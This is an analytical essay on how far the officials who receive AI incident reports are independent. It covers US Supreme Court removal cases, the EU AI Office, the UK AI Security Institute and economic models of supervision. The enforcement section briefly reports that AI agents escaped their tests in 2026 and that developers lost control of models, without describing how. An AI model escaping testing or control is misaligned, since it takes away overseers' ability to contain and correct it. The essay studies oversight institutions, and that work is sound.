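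Slaughter was out of office for most of the fifteen months between her dismissal and the final ruling, even though the lower courts sided with her. An official dismissed the day after she receives a damaging report needs a remedy that works within days. Even before June 2026, the emergency rulings had made for-cause protection nearly useless for returning an official to office that quickly.

### What the Court decided in *Slaughter*

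Roberts argues that all executive power belongs to the president and that other officials may use it only as his assistants. On this view, the president does not really direct an assistant he cannot dismiss. Because the FTC's members use executive power, he must be able to dismiss them at will.

Most of the practical consequences depend on how the Court identifies executive power. Roberts noted that the FTC writes rules with the force of law, including rules on what counts as "unfair or deceptive". It also investigates companies, judges some of the resulting cases itself, and sues in the name of the United States, as in a case that ended with a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025. Under his general test, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it".

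The Supreme Court kept only one part of *Humphrey's Executor*, so an agency with no executive power need not fall under the rule. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", but may not "foist" them on the president. He also cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Court had distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress do its work. The part of the opinion with the *Buckley* passage also leaves open whether some functions fall outside the president's control. Five of the six justices in the majority joined that part, while Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the rest of the opinion.

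The Court did not decide what happens to an agency's powers once its members lose their protection from dismissal. In earlier cases it struck out the protection and left the rest of the statute in force. Gorsuch, who joined the majority and wrote separately, was worried about this. Congress had given independent commissions the power to write rules, and sometimes in effect to create crimes, perhaps only because it thought no president would control them, and now a president does. He wrote that a business out of favour with the White House might fend off an investigation by the communications regulator, but asked whether it could also survive a hostile FTC rule, a workplace-safety case and a prosecution. Congress cannot easily take the powers back, because a president can veto the attempt and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch wants the courts to restrict what Congress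 may delegate.

For AI developers, his concurrence is probably the most important of the opinions. The administration put pressure on Anthropic through procurement and an export control, both of which the president already controlled. After *Slaughter*, the president can also dismiss the heads of commissions that regulate a developer's mergers, advertising, securities filings and labour relations. A developer deciding whether to report candidly on the government's use of its model therefore has more to fear than it had in February 2026, even if control of the office that receives the report never changes.

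### Who answers for a buried report

The majority's best argument is about democracy more than eighteenth-century history. Alexander Hamilton defended having a single president by arguing that a committee "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". With one person in charge, Roberts wrote, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He added that an agency protected from the president is still subject to politics, with more influence going to Congress, which funds it. He could quote a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenters, in support. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, made the same argument more bluntly for the Pacific Legal Foundation, writing that protected officials had set policy and brought cases with "no meaningful check on their power".

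This argument is serious when a report concerns a company. Suppose a developer warns a protected commission that its model gives amateurs usable instructions for making a nerve agent, and the commissioners play the warning down because they hope to work in the industry later. Under the old law, a president who disliked their judgement would have had to prove something like neglect of duty to remove them. If he can dismiss them at will, he can do so the same day, and if he doesn't, his opponents can campaign on his failure to act.

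The argument is much weaker when the report concerns the president. Roberts quoted Hamilton on two protections that a single executive gives the public: the restraint of public opinion and the chance of "discovering with facility and clearness the misconduct of the persons they trust". But public opinion can restrain a president only for conduct that people have discovered. If he can dismiss the official who holds the evidence before anyone publishes it, voters may never learn of the misconduct or who was responsible. Roberts did not discuss agencies whose job is to inform the public about the executive branch, and he did not need to, because the FTC isn't one.

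Sotomayor replied mainly that accountability to the president is one value among several, including continuity and impartiality, and that the balance between them differs from one agency to the next. She argued that presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC, since they chose its chair, shaped its budget and could dismiss a commissioner who did the job badly. The commission's priorities did change with each administration. She also quoted nineteenth-century warnings about officials who could be dismissed at will. Joseph Story, a justice and the author of a leading treatise on the Constitution, feared that they would become "the mere tools and creatures of the president". Senator Daniel Webster expected flattery to replace public spirit.

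Her most concrete point was about party balance. Congress had allowed no more than three of the FTC's five members to come from one party, so that some commissioners would have a motive to object in public. A president who can dismiss members at will can remove everyone from the other party and leave the seats empty. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two members, both Republicans. For a body that receives AI reports, losing the minority members could matter more than losing the chair, because a dissenting commissioner is the person most likely to tell a legislator or a reporter that a report exists.

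Sotomayor admitted that neither she nor the majority knew whether presidential control would make government better or worse, and said that elected politicians should decide the question for that reason. That leaves her case dependent on evidence that neither side put before the Court.

### Why Federal Reserve governors kept their protection

On the same day, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in office while her case continues, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). In August 2025 the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency had accused her of claiming two homes as her main residence at the same time on mortgage papers in 2021, before she joined the board. Within half an hour Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!", and five days later he announced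 that he had dismissed her for cause. No president had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the central bank's 111-year history.

Roberts also wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), and its constitutional part rests on the early history of American banking. In 1791 the First Congress created a national bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders. Private shareholders chose 20 of the 25 directors of the second national bank in 1816. Hamilton had warned that even the "suspicion" of political manipulation would ruin such a bank's credit. Roberts concluded that the founders had accepted independent control of the currency from the start, and that the Federal Reserve continues their arrangement under modern conditions. The government did not dispute that the governors' protection from dismissal was constitutional.

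Justices on both sides of *Slaughter* thought this distinction was weak. Thomas, dissenting in *Cook*, argued that the early banks had no governmental power and did not set monetary policy, so they were no precedent for the Federal Reserve. Sotomayor joined the majority in *Cook*, but asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why the founders' fear of political interference should protect only agencies concerned with money. Fear of how markets would react seems to be a large part of the reason for the distinction. Justice Brett Kavanaugh said he would not "risk destabilizing the U. S. economy" by leaving the question unresolved.

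Neither ground would do much to protect an AI regulator from dismissal. No independent body of the 1790s did anything similar, and investors would not panic if the president dismissed an official who reads incident reports. Making the Federal Reserve the country's AI regulator would also be legally risky, because the Supreme Court said in a footnote that it was not suggesting Congress could give the bank new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

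In *Cook*, the Court explained how for-cause protection works for officials who still have it. It rejected the government's arguments that the president alone decides what counts as cause, that any doubt about a governor's integrity is enough, and that courts cannot keep a dismissed governor in office while she sues. Judges may review the president's reason, which must be substantial and imply unfitness for the post. The official must also get an explanation of the evidence and a chance to reply, though an exchange of letters would be enough. Trump may still try again to dismiss Cook if he follows this procedure, because the Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations are true or whether they would justify dismissal.

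Roberts set a high bar for the same practical reason the justices gave in 1935. If any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext, he wrote, a governor would know it, and it would weigh on him "as he decided what to say and how to vote". Roberts thus accepted that the threat of dismissal changes what officials say, though he held in *Slaughter* that the Constitution requires that threat for most agencies. The two positions are consistent on his theory, because an executive official is supposed to be responsive to the president. But *Slaughter* therefore gives no reason to think that officials who can lose their jobs at any moment will report freely.

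### Three versions of an AI commission

Suppose Congress creates a five-member Frontier AI Commission, with staggered seven-year terms and no more than three members from one party. The president may dismiss members only for cause. A developer wants to tell the commission about the federal agency that had a model rank opposition organisers and invent grounds for investigating them. Whether courts would uphold the members' protection from dismissal depends on what else Congress asks them to do.

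**A commission that makes rules and sues.** The first version decides which models Congress's statute covers, writes binding rules on testing, and takes developers to court for breaking them. Its powers would be almost exactly those the Court described in *Slaughter*, so its members' protection from dismissal would be void. If judges did as they usually have, they would strike out the protection and leave the powers. Congress would have given the president a new means of control over every frontier developer, despite intending to create a watchdog independent of him. The developer in the example would be reporting to people whom the president could dismiss that evening and who could open a case against it.

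**A commission that only receives and publishes reports.** In the second version, the members read what developers send, ask questions, and publish their findings, but cannot issue fines or orders. Their work resembles the reporting the FTC once did for Congress, and the "investigative and informative" powers in *Buckley*. This version has a fair chance of keeping its members' protection from dismissal, particularly if the statute makes Congress the main audience.

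The commission would have difficulty getting developers to file. If it can demand documents, define what counts as an incident, or penalise a company that stays silent, it begins to carry out a mandate against private parties. Congress could avoid this by writing the full duty into the statute and leaving enforcement to the Justice Department. But the president controls the Justice Department, which would be unlikely to sue a developer for failing to report the administration's own misconduct. Developers could report safely, at least as far as the commission is concerned, but those that preferred to protect their federal contracts would stay silent, and nobody would compel them to report. Making the commission safer in court therefore makes it more dependent on voluntary reports, which CAISI also relies on.

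The example of the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, suggests that even this may be too optimistic. In her dissent, Sotomayor listed the board among the commissions now likely to come under full presidential control. This is weak evidence of how a court would rule, because a dissenter has good reason to make such a list long. The majority did not mention the board.

**A commission inside the legislative branch.** In the third version, the commission is part of Congress's own staff. The president could not dismiss its members, and this version best fits Roberts's statement that Congress may create agencies to help with its own functions. Because Congress would control the commission, it could only gather, analyse and publish information, and could not enforce anything. Under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), Congress cannot keep for itself the power to remove an officer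 who executes the laws, except by impeachment.

The commission would also be independent of the president, but not of politicians. When the president's party controls both houses, party leaders could cut the commission's budget or replace its members. But power in Congress is divided between two chambers and many committees, and a report is hard to keep secret once it reaches a committee with minority-party members. The commission is probably the best of the three recipients for the organisers' case, provided the developer is willing to file and the contract isn't classified.

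All three versions need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, and a president who expects to be the subject of the reports has little reason to sign.

None of this binds the states, because *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers under Article II. How far a governor may dismiss state officials depends on the state's constitution and laws. California or New York could give the official who receives AI reports a fixed term and protection from dismissal without cause, if its constitution allowed it. Neither state does so now. The protection would help with reports about companies or the governor, but the exclusions in both states' laws would still apply to reports about the federal government.

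### Below the level of commissioner

The Supreme Court expressly left several questions for later cases, including whether Congress may restrict the dismissal of judges on the Tax Court and similar bodies outside the ordinary judiciary. The majority did not address inferior officers or career civil servants, the people who would read AI reports.

The older precedents on inferior officers still stand. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Court allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of an officer appointed by a department head, and *Morrison* confirmed this a century later. CAISI's head, whom the Commerce Secretary picks, would probably count as an inferior officer or an ordinary employee. Congress could give that person a five-year term and allow the Secretary to dismiss them only for cause. A testing centre that measures models and publishes results but cannot make rules comes about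 as close as a federal office can to the "limited duties" that the exception required.

If the law survived, *Cook* suggests that a court would require notice and a chance to reply, because the Court derived that requirement from a fixed term combined with a for-cause rule. The high threshold for cause might not apply, since Roberts tied it to the Federal Reserve's special position. The Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will, could still leave the centre short of staff or forbid it to publish.

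The exception may not last. Roberts quoted James Madison's description of a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officers up to the president, and wrote that everyone within the president's "general administrative control" must be removable at will. Sotomayor pointed out that a protected inferior officer breaks the chain just as a protected commissioner does, and that the government's own lawyer had not denied this at the hearing. Gillian Metzger, a professor of administrative law at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the language was "exceptionally broad" and that the Court had notably made no exception for civil-service protections. The Congressional Research Service treats both groups' status as unresolved, and also asks whether a president could dismiss an inferior officer directly, without going through the department that made the appointment.

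The administration has begun to remove civil servants' protection against dismissal without waiting for an answer. The law already denies that protection to employees whose posts involve making or advocating policy. Gorsuch noted that in 2026 the government reclassified "tens of thousands" of additional positions under that exception, in independent agencies as well as ordinary departments. An engineer's superiors at a testing centre could classify even model evaluation as policy work. Civil servants who believe they were dismissed unlawfully usually appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members could previously be dismissed only for cause. Sotomayor named the board among the agencies the president may now control, but it mainly decides cases, and the majority left open the possibility that such bodies might keep their protection.

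## The EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute

European Union law gives some regulators more protection than the US Constitution now allows. Since 1995, EU law has required data protection authorities, which police the handling of personal information, to act with "complete independence", and the EU's highest court has enforced this requirement against three national governments. Frontier developers instead report to the EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is part of a government ministry.

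### Where the AI Office sits

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, negotiates trade deals and enforces many EU rules against companies and member states. Twenty-seven commissioners, one from each member state, lead the Commission, and one of them serves as president. Permanent officials staff its departments.

The European Commission set up the AI Office on its own, before the EU's AI Act became law. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed the Office in the digital policy department, DG CONNECT, and made it subject to that department's yearly management plan. The Office evaluates models, investigates breaches and helps prepare the Commission's decisions. It must also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to economic growth, so the office that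 receives a report of a dangerous flaw is also expected to help the industry expand.

The AI Act did not turn the Office into a separate body. Under Article 64, the Commission develops its AI expertise through the Office, and member states must help. According to the definition accompanying *Article 64* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, references to the AI Office in the Act "shall be construed as references to the Commission". A developer that reports to the Office is therefore legally reporting to the Commission. The Commission could probably move the Office to another department by amending its own decision, without asking the European Parliament.

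### What developers send

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the Act's test for "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

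The EU defines a serious incident much more broadly than California defines a critical safety incident. It covers a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, with no minimum number of victims.

Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while Meta has not signed. Signatories to the safety chapter promise to send the Office their safety framework and a report on the risks and safeguards of each systemic-risk model, normally by the time they release the model. They must also send a first incident report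 within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days of a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten days of a death, and fifteen days of most other harms, including breaches of fundamental rights.

The public sees little of these reports. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the Act binds the Commission to confidentiality.

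Developers' employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can also report suspected breaches directly and anonymously to the Office, through a channel open since November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). This helps if a company's managers are hiding something, but not if the Commission is, because the Commission's own AI Office reads the messages.

### Enforcement since August 2026

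The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the steps. The Office can demand documents and, if they aren't enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, to withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American reporting arrangement includes the power to take a model off the market.

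The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave the Office more powers over AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots that are built on a model. These powers apply when one corporate group makes both the model and the system, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Officials can enter business premises, copy and seal records, question staff, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

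The amendments also require the Office to publish its decisions in these cases, including decisions to close a case because it found no breach. Officials therefore cannot open formal proceedings and then quietly drop them, although they can avoid opening any. The rule does not cover the reports themselves or proceedings that concern only a model.

So far the Office has mostly asked developers for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be accurate. If the term means the same for models, the Office had not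 yet compelled anyone to answer.

The Commission's tone sharpened after AI agents escaped from their tests in summer 2026. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a binding order against a model developer.

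It may not have the power to issue one over these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reported that lawyers think the Act therefore does not cover the escapes. The Commission can reply that the Act also requires developers to assess systemic risks arising from a model's "development". If the lawyers are right, developers could keep incidents as alarming as these to themselves without breaking the Act.

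The Office also has few people to read what it receives. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. The Omnibus entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". The Parliament and the national governments, which set the budget together, can therefore still refuse the request.

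### Who can instruct or remove the people in charge

A director in DG CONNECT runs the AI Office. The director takes instructions from the department's director-general, who works under the commissioner for technology, currently Henna Virkkunen. Under the EU's staff rules, the Commission can transfer a director to another post, or retire a senior official early, "in the interests of the service" and without proving misconduct. The official would keep some income and could challenge the decision in the EU's courts. These rules give the director more financial protection than the NSA director has, but the director can still lose the post.

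National governments nominate commissioners for five-year terms but can't dismiss them. A commissioner must resign if the Commission's president asks, and the Court of Justice can remove one for serious misconduct. The European Parliament can dismiss the Commission only as a whole, which takes two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. It has never done so, and a motion in July 2025 failed by 360 votes to 175.

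The president also has informal power over commissioners. Thierry Breton signed the decision that created the AI Office. He resigned eight months later, saying that President Ursula von der Leyen had asked France to nominate someone else for the next term.

### The scientific panel

The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of outsiders. The Commission appointed its 60 members, most of them academics, in June 2026. If the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" explaining why. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, after informing a board on which all the member states sit. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer.

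The European Commission has some control over the panel. It chose the members for renewable 24-month terms and had each sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the AI Office provides the secretariat. But the Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone, and a professor who loses a part-time advisory role still has a career, which makes her harder to intimidate than an official whose next promotion depends on the department.

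The panel's main weakness is that the Commission doesn't have to act on its alerts. If the Commission acts, it must tell the board, so 27 governments learn of the experts' concerns, but the Act does not expressly require it to tell anyone if it does nothing. The panel is at least examining the right events, and held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

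### What "complete independence" means for data protection

In three cases the Commission brought against member states, the Court of Justice has worked out in detail what it takes to protect a supervisor from politicians.

*Commission v Germany* (2010) concerned offices that supervised how private companies in the German states handled personal data. The state governments could review those offices' decisions. Germany argued that the offices only needed to be independent of the companies they supervised, and that democracy required oversight by a government answerable to parliament. The Court disagreed and read "complete independence" as freedom from any instructions or pressure, direct or indirect, including from government.

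The judges held that the "mere risk" of political influence was enough, whether or not a government had actually interfered. One reason was that officials who know they can be overruled may practise "prior compliance", deciding cases the way they think their superiors want. Another was that the public must be able to trust that the decisions are impartial. The Court answered concerns about democracy by noting that a parliament can still appoint an authority's leaders, define its powers and require it to report, and that courts can review its decisions. Chief Justice Roberts took nearly the opposite view in *Slaughter*, tying accountability to the president's power to dismiss officials.

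The Court also explained why a government might want leniency for a private company. The government may be the company's partner or customer, want its databases for tax or police work, or want to protect a business that matters to the local economy. All of these reasons apply to AI developers, which sell to governments and which many governments hope will produce growth.

In *Commission v Austria* (2012), the Court found three faults with the Austrian authority's independence, even though nobody could give its members instructions, a protection Austria thought was sufficient. The member who ran the authority's daily business was a federal official with a superior who could influence their promotion. The staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery, which the authority was supposed to supervise. The chancellor also had an unconditional right to information about everything the authority did.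 The Court did not require a separate budget, so a ministry may fund such an authority as long as it does not control the people who work there.

András Jóri began a six-year term as Hungary's data protection commissioner in 2008. Hungary replaced his office with a new authority at the start of 2012, ending his term almost three years early. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the government defended this as a reorganisation. The Court accepted that a country may redesign its institutions, but held that it must let the person in office finish the term unless the legal grounds for removal apply. Otherwise every future commissioner would work under the threat of early removal, which could lead to the same prior compliance. Roberts reasoned in much the same way about governors of the Federal Reserve in *Cook*. The ruling in Jóri's case came more than two years after he had left and did not reinstate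 him.

These judgments are weak evidence that independence makes supervisors braver, because the judges reasoned about how officials would probably behave and did not need data on their past behavior.

### Would the AI Office pass?

It would fail on almost every point.

| What the Court objected to | Case | Position at the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians could influence or replace decisions | Germany | The AI Office legally is the Commission, which the commissioners lead |
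| The manager had a superior who affected their career | Austria | The director works under a director-general and a commissioner |
| Staff belonged to a body the authority supervised | Austria | Staff belong to DG CONNECT, which also promotes AI |
| The head of government could demand any information | Austria | The Office is inside the Commission, with no legal barrier between them |
| A reorganisation ended a fixed term early | Hungary | The director has no protected term to end |

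The AI Office isn't breaking the law, because the independence requirement comes from data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and neither extends it to AI in general. But under the AI Act, when police, border guards or courts use high-risk AI, the national supervisor must be a data protection authority or another body that meets the same standard of independence. Legislators evidently thought a supervisor needed protection from politicians when the state was the user, yet they gave the supervision of frontier models to a political body. The Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later, so there is little experience yet of how the national supervisors will behave.

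### A check on national governments

A good reply to the table is that the Court was worried about national governments, and no national government can dismiss a commissioner or the AI Office's director. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. The three data protection cases support this reply, since the Commission sued Germany, Austria and Hungary and won each time.

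This could matter in a case like that of the opposition organisers. If a national interior ministry had made the request, the developer might have to report a breach of fundamental rights. The Code would give it fifteen days to do so, and the report would go to an office that the interior minister doesn't control. No American arrangement would require a report in such a case.

The minister could try to avoid this by calling the project a national security matter, since the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Omnibus also leaves many government uses to national supervisors, including systems that police and border authorities provide themselves. If the AI Office wants access to a public authority's data or AI system, the European Parliament and Council require the national market surveillance authority to assist it.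 That authority could help, but it could also warn the ministry. The Commission's leaders also need national governments' support for their laws and budgets, so they might hesitate to accuse a large member state.

When the Commission is the user, the developer's report goes to the institution it is about. The European Data Protection Supervisor, a separate official whom only the Court of Justice can dismiss, oversees AI systems that EU institutions use. This is real protection, but developers don't have to send the Supervisor their incident reports on models. The Commission's record of disclosing information about its own leaders is also poor. In May 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to give *The New York Times* text messages between von der Leyen and the head of Pfizer, because the Commission had not plausibly explained why it did not have them.

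### Trade pressure from the United States

A US president cannot dismiss EU officials, but he can penalize Europe for enforcing its rules. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) reports that the United States openly asked for concessions on digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs, which Teresa Ribera, a Commission vice-president, called blackmail. In August 2025, Trump threatened sanctions against officials who enforced the EU's law on online platforms, according to Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025). That December, after the Commission fined the social network X, the State Department barred Breton from entering the United States. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", as Soares reported.

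The Commission did fine X and Google, which counts against the idea that it simply gives in, but there is some evidence that trade affected its timing. Reuters reported in September 2025 that the Commission had held back a fine on Google's advertising business while it waited for Washington to cut tariffs on European cars. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later.

None of these cases fell under the AI Act, and Bruegel had found no evidence by March 2026 that the Commission had enforced its digital laws wrongly. But it added that such evidence would be hard to find, because weak enforcement often consists of investigations that never start. It did point to earlier policy retreats. In 2021 the Commission suspended work on a digital tax after American pressure, and in 2024 it dropped sovereignty requirements from a cloud certification scheme.

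The Commission is vulnerable because it both negotiates on trade and enforces the digital rules, so it can offer lenient enforcement in exchange for relief on trade. Bruegel argued in 2025 that an independent agency would remove this temptation, since the Commission couldn't bargain with decisions it did not control. The EU's securities regulator and its new anti-money-laundering authority are existing models. Their heads serve fixed terms and can be removed only for serious misconduct or if they can no longer do the job.

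By March 2026, however, Bruegel recommended such an agency only for the law on online platforms. It judged that the AI rules were still changing too fast, and that the Commission would lose the experts it needed to rewrite them. This is a reasonable argument about competence, but keeping enforcement in the Commission does not reduce the risk of interference. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider in 2029 whether the EU needs an agency to enforce the Act, so the Commission will be assessing whether to give up its own powers.

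Britain offers a test of the bargaining argument. In January 2026 the State Department threatened retaliation after Ofcom, the independent communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. Bruegel considered the threat empty because ministers have no control over Ofcom's investigations or fines. That seems too confident, since a British government with a majority in Parliament can change the law that gives Ofcom its powers. But passing an Act takes months and happens in public, while a European commissioner can delay a case quickly and privately.

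### The British institute

The UK AISI has none of Ofcom's legal protection. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with no separate legal existence, and no Act of Parliament created it or defines its job. When British civil servants use a minister's powers, the law normally treats their decisions as the minister's own. Developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily. It isn't a regulator, so it can't demand a report, fine a company or block a release.

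The UK AI Security Institute's staff have more security than American political appointees. Civil servants are supposed to serve governments of any party impartially, and employment law protects them from unfair dismissal but doesn't guarantee them a particular post. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng removed Tom Scholar, the Treasury's most senior official, within days of becoming chancellor.

Ministers can also redirect the institute without asking Parliament. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. The department therefore promotes AI, arranges for the government to use it, and employs the people who test it.

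The institute publishes many findings about companies' models, but it has no legal right to publish against a minister's wishes. A parliamentary committee can call its director to give evidence, but under government guidance, civil servants who appear before committees speak on behalf of ministers and follow their directions. If a developer told the institute that the Home Office was using a model to rank opposition organisers, the institute could raise the matter inside government. It would normally need a minister's agreement to tell Parliament, unless an official was willing to break the rules.

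The Labour government elected in 2024 planned to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public body at some distance from ministers. That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate to do this and to make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding. The government repeatedly postponed the bill and had not introduced it by the end of 2025.

An arm's-length body can still be close to ministers. Some are executive agencies, which remain legally part of their department. Others, like Ofcom, have a board whose members ministers appoint but can remove only on stated grounds. Binding agreements would stop a developer from withholding a model, but they would do little about the Home Office case unless the statute also let the institute publish without a minister's approval.

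## What formal models say about a supervisor who can be dismissed

Since the 1980s, economists have used mathematical models to study problems much like the "prior compliance" that worried the European judges. These models show which assumptions a conclusion depends on and what happens if one is false, but they can't prove how officials behave. Economists built the models with factories, regulated companies and central banks in mind, so not every assumption applies to AI reports.

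### The supervisor in the middle

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, journal version 1986) describes a hierarchy with three levels. An agent at the bottom does the work and decides how hard to try. A principal at the top benefits from the work but can't see how hard the agent tries. The supervisor between them produces nothing and is there only to find out what the agent is doing and report it to the principal.

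In Tirole's main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer checks a sample and tells the owner how many were faulty, but he can understate the number. If the owner can see every payment among the three, she can get the truth by paying the engineer a fixed salary whatever he reports, so that he gains nothing by lying. She pays the worker less when the sample is bad.

This arrangement fails if the worker can secretly reward the engineer. A bad report would cost the worker money, so the two agree on a good report and share what the worker saves. The owner then learns nothing, however much she pays, and would be better off without an engineer. Tirole acknowledged that this was an extreme case. If the owner later sees some evidence of quality, she can tie the engineer's pay to it. The secret reward needn't be money. Tirole cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that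 foremen in a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their employees and told their superiors little.

When a report exposes a company, the public corresponds to the owner, the receiving body to the engineer, and the developer to the worker. When the report exposes incumbents, they take the worker's place. If they can also dismiss the head of the receiving body, the worker can in effect fire the engineer, and incumbents don't need a secret payment to get a favourable report. For-cause protection makes the head's salary independent of her report again, which is the best argument for it under this model. However, incumbents can still reward her with a promotion, a larger budget or a desirable ambassadorship.

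In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added the possibility that the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring altogether. A director who never asks a ministry for its logs behaves like that supervisor, whether she hopes for a reward or fears dismissal. Bac and Kucuksenel found that the principal can ignore this danger if monitoring is cheap and likely to turn something up. Testing a public chatbot may meet both conditions, but investigating how an interior ministry uses a secret system is unlikely to.

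### What a dismissal threat does to one official

In this illustrative example, the head of a receiving body values her post at 100. She has a report that would embarrass the government, and she values disclosing it at 20, perhaps because she would be proud to have done her job or thinks the public should know. She will disclose only if the chance of dismissal multiplied by 100 is less than 20, which means a chance below 20%.

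If the minister can dismiss her at will and she sees a 60% chance of dismissal if she discloses, her expected loss is 60 and she keeps quiet. If a for-cause rule reduces the chance to 10%, her expected loss is 10 and she discloses. Protection therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but weak protection may achieve nothing. She would still keep quiet if the rule reduced the chance only to 25%.

Her circumstances matter as much as the law. If she were about to retire and valued her last few months in the post at 30, a 60% chance of dismissal would mean an expected loss of only 18, and she would disclose. Incumbents who appoint the head can also choose someone who cares less about disclosure. A head who values disclosure at 5 would not disclose even if the chance of dismissal were only 10%. A for-cause rule is therefore much less useful if the incumbents have already appointed such a head.

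The example also shows why a count of dismissals can mislead. Suppose two groups of a hundred heads all have the original values of 100 and 20, but the risk of being dismissed for disclosing is 60% in one group and 10% in the other. Nobody in the high-risk group discloses, so nobody is dismissed, while everyone in the low-risk group discloses and about ten are dismissed. A researcher who only counted dismissals would conclude that the low-risk group was in more danger. The contrast would be less stark among real officials, who differ in what they value, but statistical studies have to deal with this problem.

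### What developers tell a recipient they distrust

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. The sender can lie without penalty. In the model, if the two want different things, the sender reports only a broad range that contains the truth.

Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the recipient considers every value equally likely. The recipient wants restrictions that match the danger, while the developer wants them ten points lower. Each one's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual restrictions and the ones it wants. The developer can't credibly report an exact figure. The recipient would expect it to understate the danger and would correct for that, which would lead the developer to understate it further.

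In this case, the developer can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 70. If it reports "below", the recipient sets restrictions at 35, the middle of that range, and if it reports "above", the recipient sets them at 85. A developer whose model is at exactly 70 wants restrictions of 60, which is 25 points from either result, so it gains nothing from choosing one message over the other. If the developer wanted restrictions only two points lower than the recipient did, it could credibly report which of five ranges the danger falls in. If the gap were 25 points or more, it could credibly convey nothing.

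Whether independence from politicians makes developers more candid therefore depends on the subject of the report. A developer that objects to how a ministry uses its model probably shares more aims with an independent official than with one of the minister's subordinates. But if the report is about the developer's own mistakes, a ministry that wants the industry to grow may share more of the developer's aims than a strict independent regulator does. A regulator that industry has captured might get the most detailed reports and act on them the least.

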